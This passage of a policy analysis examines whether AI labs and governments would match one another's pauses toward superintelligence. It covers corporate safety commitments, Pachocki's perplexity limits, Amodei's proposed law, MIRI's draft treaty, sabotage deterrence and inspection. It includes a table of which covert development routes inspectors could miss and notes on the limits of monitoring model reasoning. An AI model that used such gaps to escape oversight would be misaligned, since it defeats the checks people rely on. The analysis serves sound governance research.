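Anthropic has promised to use up its lead by holding back if it is well ahead. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this promise may never apply. If a careless rival is close, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

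Anthropic may soon have to decide whether it has a highly capable model. METR estimated that progress at the company had sped up by a factor of 1.9, just short of a doubling, and the confidence interval includes 2. Anthropic rewrote this part of the definition in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Two companies could both follow this policy and still race. Suppose OpenAI adopted the same text, and neither company had a clear lead or could yet show that its system was safe. Neither would have to wait. Once one could show that its system was safe, the other would have to do the same before continuing. As in a stag hunt, the policy gives each company a reason to stay careful if the other is, but it doesn't get them to start being careful.

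### Other developers' conditions

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had built a system with the same dangerous ability and without comparable precautions. This applied even to abilities that OpenAI rates "Critical", for which it would otherwise halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI would have to conclude that lowering its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

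Those conditions limit how far two companies can lower each other's standards, because each must stay more careful than the other. But if a third company were reckless, both could still lower their standards to just above its level.

Google DeepMind added a broader condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It argued that some precautions achieve little unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

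The same three companies had already made a stricter promise. They were among sixteen developers, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. They made no exception for competition. However, each company sets its own limit, so a team that wanted to go ahead could raise the limit instead of breaking the promise.

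### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to this. A year earlier, OpenAI had said only that nobody should deploy superintelligence without robust methods to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. The new wording is stronger because it also covers building superintelligence.

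OpenAI's commitment makes no exception for rivals. Taken literally, it would require a later team that adopted it to stop if the team couldn't control its system, even if someone else was about to build superintelligence. But the team would first have to admit that it couldn't control the system, and OpenAI hasn't said who would decide whether it could. OpenAI also wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind, which suggests that it would find the commitment hard to keep alone.

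OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been arguing for restraint since September. OpenAI published his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (covered in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He said the strongest argument for going fast was the need for AI that can defend people against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026), but he didn't think this excused recklessness.

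In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a way to decide where developers should stop. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over text it hasn't trained on, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A score of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−*L*), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The scores below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

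| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics, after an upgrade |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The scores change slowly while the abilities change a lot, and Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of checking the reasoning that models write out. Later limits would follow. He thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining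 as soon as 2027, and that monitoring probably won't keep up.

A later team would have to stop at the same score as the first team and then reach the same milestone. A developer can measure the score during a training run, so it could stop before finishing a model that exceeds the limit.

The score leaves out much of what makes models better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have prevented almost none of that progress.

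Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Developers train and test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger leaps in ability. A fixed step between limits could then allow far too large a leap. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that laboratories' scores aren't comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

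Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit, named anyone to check compliance, or suggested what should happen to a company that ignores the limit. Later teams can't accept or break a limit until somebody proposes a number.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he added, "we would stop".

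Unlike the promises in Anthropic's policy, this one doesn't depend on rivals, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would find out if he was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would be useful to other teams, because everyone joining would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. If Amodei's other two reasons are enough for him, no amount of cooperation from rivals would make Anthropic stop for good.

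Amodei does want everyone to slow down, and he wants a law to make them. His June proposal covered only releases. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that his November proposal would also let the authorities stop training and internal use. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
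- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency could block models above a certain level of capability unless their safety had improved to match.

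Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds, just as OpenAI gives none for its limits.

The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. Anthropic has recently produced about one internal model every six weeks. If a company subject to the law kept that pace, and each new model counted as much more capable, its researchers would always have one to three newer models that they couldn't yet use to build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement considerably, though a company could reduce the effect by improving its models in steps too small to count as much more capable.

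Under such a law, a later team in the United States would have to wait, so the first team wouldn't need to trust it to do so. The law wouldn't bind a team in China. For that case, Amodei would rely on negotiations and on limiting China's access to chips.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the CEO's proposal wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

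Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a real prisoner's dilemma that assurance wouldn't help, because each company would do better by racing even if the other slowed down. If each would slow down once it had that assurance, they are in a stag hunt, and a law or a reliable shared limit could be enough to get both to slow down.

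### What governments say

The US government has shown little interest in a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of these measures requires a company to stop, although an auditor might make it harder to hide a reason to stop.

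The administration has restricted AI when it saw a threat to national security. But its June order to Anthropic limited who could use two models and did not stop the company from building stronger ones, so the order is weak evidence that the government would make a first team wait.

Chinese officials have spoken about brakes too, but more favourably. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work, though he didn't offer to slow down. When Amodei called for pacing, the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, described his proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper's reaction doesn't commit the government, but it suggests that Beijing could mistake an American offer of restraint for a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin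 would have.

Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has promised to hold back if the other does. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The U.S. calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could help after an accident, and the talks might eventually lead to limits.

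### Letters, polls and forecasts

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. The ban would cover everyone, so signing is weak evidence about whether a person would want one company to stop alone.

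In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a public appeal that Constantin lists among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so most staff at these companies evidently didn't sign. Still, if a company's leaders wanted to break a promise to stop, they might have trouble with the employees who signed.

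The public seems more cautious than the companies. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% may be partly due to the wording, since it is hard to disagree with "proven safe".

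Support is lower when the question is less one-sided. In an April 2023 survey of about 2,400 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov found 58% to 61% support using other wordings.

None of these questions mentioned a rival that continues development. A 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 Americans came closer. About four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least three in five must have held both views. A president could cite the survey as public support for either waiting or racing.

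Forecasters have published many estimates of when AI will reach various abilities, but there seems to be no prominent forecast of whether one developer would match another's pause. Pachocki said in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, but he gave no probability. Forecasters could ask a more precise question, such as whether a particular company would stop its largest training run within a month if a named competitor publicly stopped its own.

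### Whether the promises predicted what happened

For 29 months, Anthropic had a written promise to pause, but it announced no training pause. It dropped the promise in February 2026, then paused some training that summer and delayed a pretraining run in November. A rival that had relied on the written policy to predict Anthropic's behavior would have been wrong both before and after the promise was dropped. Most likely, Anthropic didn't think its models had become dangerous enough to require a pause while the promise was in force. Its own incidents then gave it a reason to stop in the summer. It delayed the November run because it had decided that its next model needed better security and alignment, and Amodei said the delay didn't follow an incident.

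In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount.

The companies have been better at keeping less demanding promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside evaluators after promising in September to do so, but Mowshowitz says neither has given them the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

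So a first team shouldn't treat a rival's written policy as strong evidence about *q*, the chance that the others will wait. A few cases can't show how often companies keep such promises, and none has been tested when a company could win the race outright. But companies have been free to rewrite their promises whenever they became inconvenient. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so a rival that was waiting because of the old version might get no warning. Promising several months' notice before weakening the policy would require little of the company now and would give rivals a better reason to rely on it.

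## How soon others catch up, and whether their restraint could be checked

Most leads may last no more than several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares developers using an index that combines dozens of tests into one score. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer's lag is how long ago the leader first reached that developer's current best score.

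### How far apart the teams are

The leading American developers keep overtaking each other. Measured against the index's trend, OpenAI was almost six months behind in September 2024 and about a month and a half ahead by December. Google DeepMind has been anywhere from seven months behind to slightly ahead, and xAI from one month to nearly a year behind. A single release can close a gap of several months, as GPT-5.5 did about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos.

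Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot revived the argument about this gap when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but beat Fable 5 on only 12. A company can choose which tests to publish, so an outside rating is better evidence. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

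Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter for a pause because nobody can recall them. Epoch AI put them three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, and four months behind for the period since January 2026. They lag further on some skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found them four to seven months behind in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In the autumn, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported lags of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

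All these lags measure how long ago the leader had the score a rival has now. If the leader stops, what matters is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current score, which can be longer. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and a developer improving by 14 points a year needs almost seven months, not four, to gain eight points. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), shows the same difference on another index. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already nine points above it.

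The index is also too imprecise to measure a short lead. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. That interval spans 2.4 months of progress, and the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spans four months, so two companies could each sincerely believe they were two months ahead. Outsiders can usually test only released models, so a company with a strong unreleased model may be further ahead than it looks, unless its rivals have one too.

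### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Rivals don't have to repeat all of the leader's work. They can read its papers, hire its staff and use everyone else's discoveries. Carlsmith used an estimate that the necessary computation halves every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

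Theft is even faster, because a rival that steals a finished model's weights catches up as soon as it has enough chips to run the model. A team can largely prevent rivals from training on its model's answers (distillation) by keeping the model internal, but theft remains possible as long as the weights exist.

AI-assisted research can lengthen a lead. Suppose a team is three months ahead and has been working at 1.9 times the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic. A rival still working at the old pace would need 5.7 months to do the same work. But if the rival's AI helps it just as much, it needs only three months. The leader therefore keeps its advantage longest if it has much better research tools than its rivals and doesn't sell them.

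Control of chips can also slow rivals, at least foreign ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. American limits on chip exports to China, which Amodei wants to keep, don't slow other American companies. They presumably lengthen the American lead over China, though China is building its own supply chain.

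### How much time a pause buys

The next table applies these gaps to the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes about 18% of the remaining risk each year.

| Who holds back | Who catches up first | Time gained | Risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | Perhaps 3 months | 19% |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 7 months | 18% |
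| All American and Chinese companies | Someone else | About 2 years | 13% |

The two-year figure is a rough guess by Scher and colleagues, who also think an American pause would gain about six months. They add that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so the gaps might be quite different by the time someone can build it.

One company's pause therefore achieves little in this example. The calculation about burning a lead assumed that the first team could cut its risk from 20% to 15%. At this rate of safety progress, that would take about 17 months, longer than any gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. A three-month lead would let the team cut its risk by only one percentage point. If a rival would run a 40% risk, even a 5% chance of misjudging the lead and letting the rival go first would cancel that gain. Anthropic's mistake about its lead with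 Mythos suggests the chance could easily be higher.

A short pause would be more useful if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest just after the team has built the system. But to get a pause of years instead of months, the first team needs its rivals to stop too.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Building that record might take decades.

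The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would handle the daily work. Other countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. Those that refused would have trouble buying chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions.

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

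| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of older models | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train some existing models, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

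To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

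If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an inspection, and if the council approved, the other would have to open the site within 24 hours. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. Countries would normally respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This would apply to countries outside the agreement too.

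The inspection rule is weak because the council must be unanimous, so either China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own soil. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious, but the other side might then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking without proof.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this agreement doesn't exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and adding the limits in stages. They also say delay makes the agreement harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres.

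### What inspectors could and couldn't see

The parts of the agreement that cover large chip clusters are the easiest to check. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and think one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

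Small clusters could still break the rules. At the speed above, 100 hidden chips would pass 10^24 operations in about four months, and 1,000 would do so in 12 days. Much larger training runs would take far longer, with 1,000 chips needing over three years to reach 10^26 operations. But if algorithms kept improving threefold every year, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. The limit on computation would therefore remain effective only if research on better algorithms stopped too.

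| What a team might do | Whether outsiders could catch it today |
|---|---|
| Build a very large secret data centre | Very probably |
| Hide a few hundred chips | Perhaps not, unless an insider talks |
| Train a banned model in a declared data centre | Probably, with inspectors on site |
| Use a permitted model to do AI research | Not reliably |
| Develop better algorithms in secret | Not reliably |

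In a declared data centre, inspectors could compare power use and network traffic with what the operator says it is doing, and rerun some of its work to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If nothing else worked, they could have the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop chips that could securely report their own use.

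The proposed ban on algorithm research would instead rely on inspectors, who would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in risky organisations. This may be more feasible than it sounds, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. But Carlsmith doubts that the United States could ever be confident that China had no secret, state-backed group working on algorithms, and he thinks the surveillance needed for such confidence would be frightening. This is a large part of why he expects chip controls to work for years rather than decades, even if the limits tighten as algorithms improve.

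One of the agreement's assumptions is already out of date. Scher and colleagues assumed that countries could safely keep running existing models because those models couldn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used finished models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this automation is starting. Monitoring what a model does for thousands of researchers is much harder than counting chips, and it comes much closer to exposing a company's secrets.

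Secrecy also makes it hard to decide when a team may continue. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't build AI and has no reason to pass it on. Carlsmith points out that an international body would employ people from rival countries. If the United States had to prove its next system was safe by explaining its best methods, it would have to assume that China would learn them, and any secret project could use them too. A simple ban avoids this problem, but it gives nobody a way to show that continuing is safe.

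In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that see each other's hidden progress sooner can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger. Evaluators who work inside a company can see some of what inspectors would miss, such as which team is using an AI model, but they see only what the company lets them see. Even a researcher may not know whether a new idea will make models safer, more capable or both.

### Deterring rivals with sabotage

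Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no major state will let a rival gain total dominance through AI if it can prevent this. If one state seemed about to succeed, others would spy on its project and sabotage it, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. States that expected this would see little to gain by racing. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

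This would make waiting less dangerous for the first team's country, which could hold back and still stop a foreign rival that went ahead. It also doesn't require trust or a treaty. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in the threat arising from how states already behave, but he thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail if a country learned to defend its data centres.

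It also depends on rivals seeing the danger in time. Satellites can find a huge data centre, but from outside it is hard to tell whether the chips are training a superintelligent system or answering customers' questions. If the decisive step is a better algorithm, a rival may not know what to attack, or may learn of it only after the system is running. A nervous government might also bomb an ordinary training run by mistake and start a war.

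Threats of sabotage also wouldn't let two companies in the same country restrain each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can't threaten to destroy each other's data centres. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI didn't, only the US government could legally stop OpenAI. A foreign government might sabotage OpenAI, but that would depend on how it judged the situation.

Sabotage could still play a smaller part, as a threat that helps enforce a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately put their approved data centres where others could easily attack them. Each would then know it could respond if the other threw out the inspectors.

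### A slow race in the open

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a deal among all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly, and the last stretch would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

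Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check a company's safety work. This would partly solve the problem of trade secrets, because a team would no longer have to choose between hiding its methods and proving its system is safe.

Publishing algorithms would also shorten every lead, because it would help anyone with enough chips copy the company that published them, including countries outside the deal. The plan therefore depends even more than MIRI's on knowing where the chips are. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that a company had published everything. They could compare its published methods with what its models can do and ask questions if the models seemed too good, but a company with a secret improvement might not release the model that used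 it.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan soon. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### What enforced restraint could cost

A body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power. Carlsmith isn't very worried about this within a country, where a regulator can be separate from the developers, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any. Between countries there is no neutral regulator, so whoever enforces the limits is likely to be developing AI too. He is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain military dominance and then imposes restraint on everyone else.

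Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. This is a good argument if the alternative to tracking is a race that somebody wins, but it is less convincing if the alternative is ordinary national regulation, which would require far less surveillance. Carlsmith suggests limiting the risk of misuse by dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

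Another worry is that democracies would give up their lead over authoritarian states. MIRI admits that its proposed agreement would have this effect, because American and Chinese companies would have to stay below the same limit however far ahead the Americans had been. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss this downside. In practice a pause gives the country that is behind more time to catch up, although a deal could in principle keep everyone where they are.

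Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replies in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that there is no such lead worth protecting. He calls the contest a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes. He expects each country to restrain its own companies for its own sake, as it already does by testing medicines, and to get most of the benefits of AI from tools that people can control. Once the United States and China had both done this, they would have reason to press everyone else to do the same.

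His reply works only if whoever finishes first will probably lose control. One reader thought the real disagreement was about whether loss of control is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely. Someone who gives a democratic first team an 80% chance of success, as in the earlier example, can reasonably fear losing the race. But that estimate also leaves a 20% chance that the democratic team kills everyone.

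Finally, progress could build up during a halt and arrive all at once when it ends. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run after a three-year pause would achieve as much as one with 27 times the compute before it, even on the same chips. After a five-year pause, the factor would be 243. Neither society nor safety researchers would have had a chance to get used to the steps in between.

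MIRI's draft would limit the progress that could build up during a pause and be released when it ends. It would do this by banning the research and, if necessary, capping how many chips factories make each year. There would be little progress to release if the bans worked, but if they failed, most of it would belong to whoever had cheated. Carlsmith prefers a series of steps to one long pause, and progress would arrive more gradually that way. The AI Futures plan also avoids a sudden jump by never stopping completely, but its companies would keep getting closer to superintelligence, so any company that dropped out of the deal would need less further progress to reach it.
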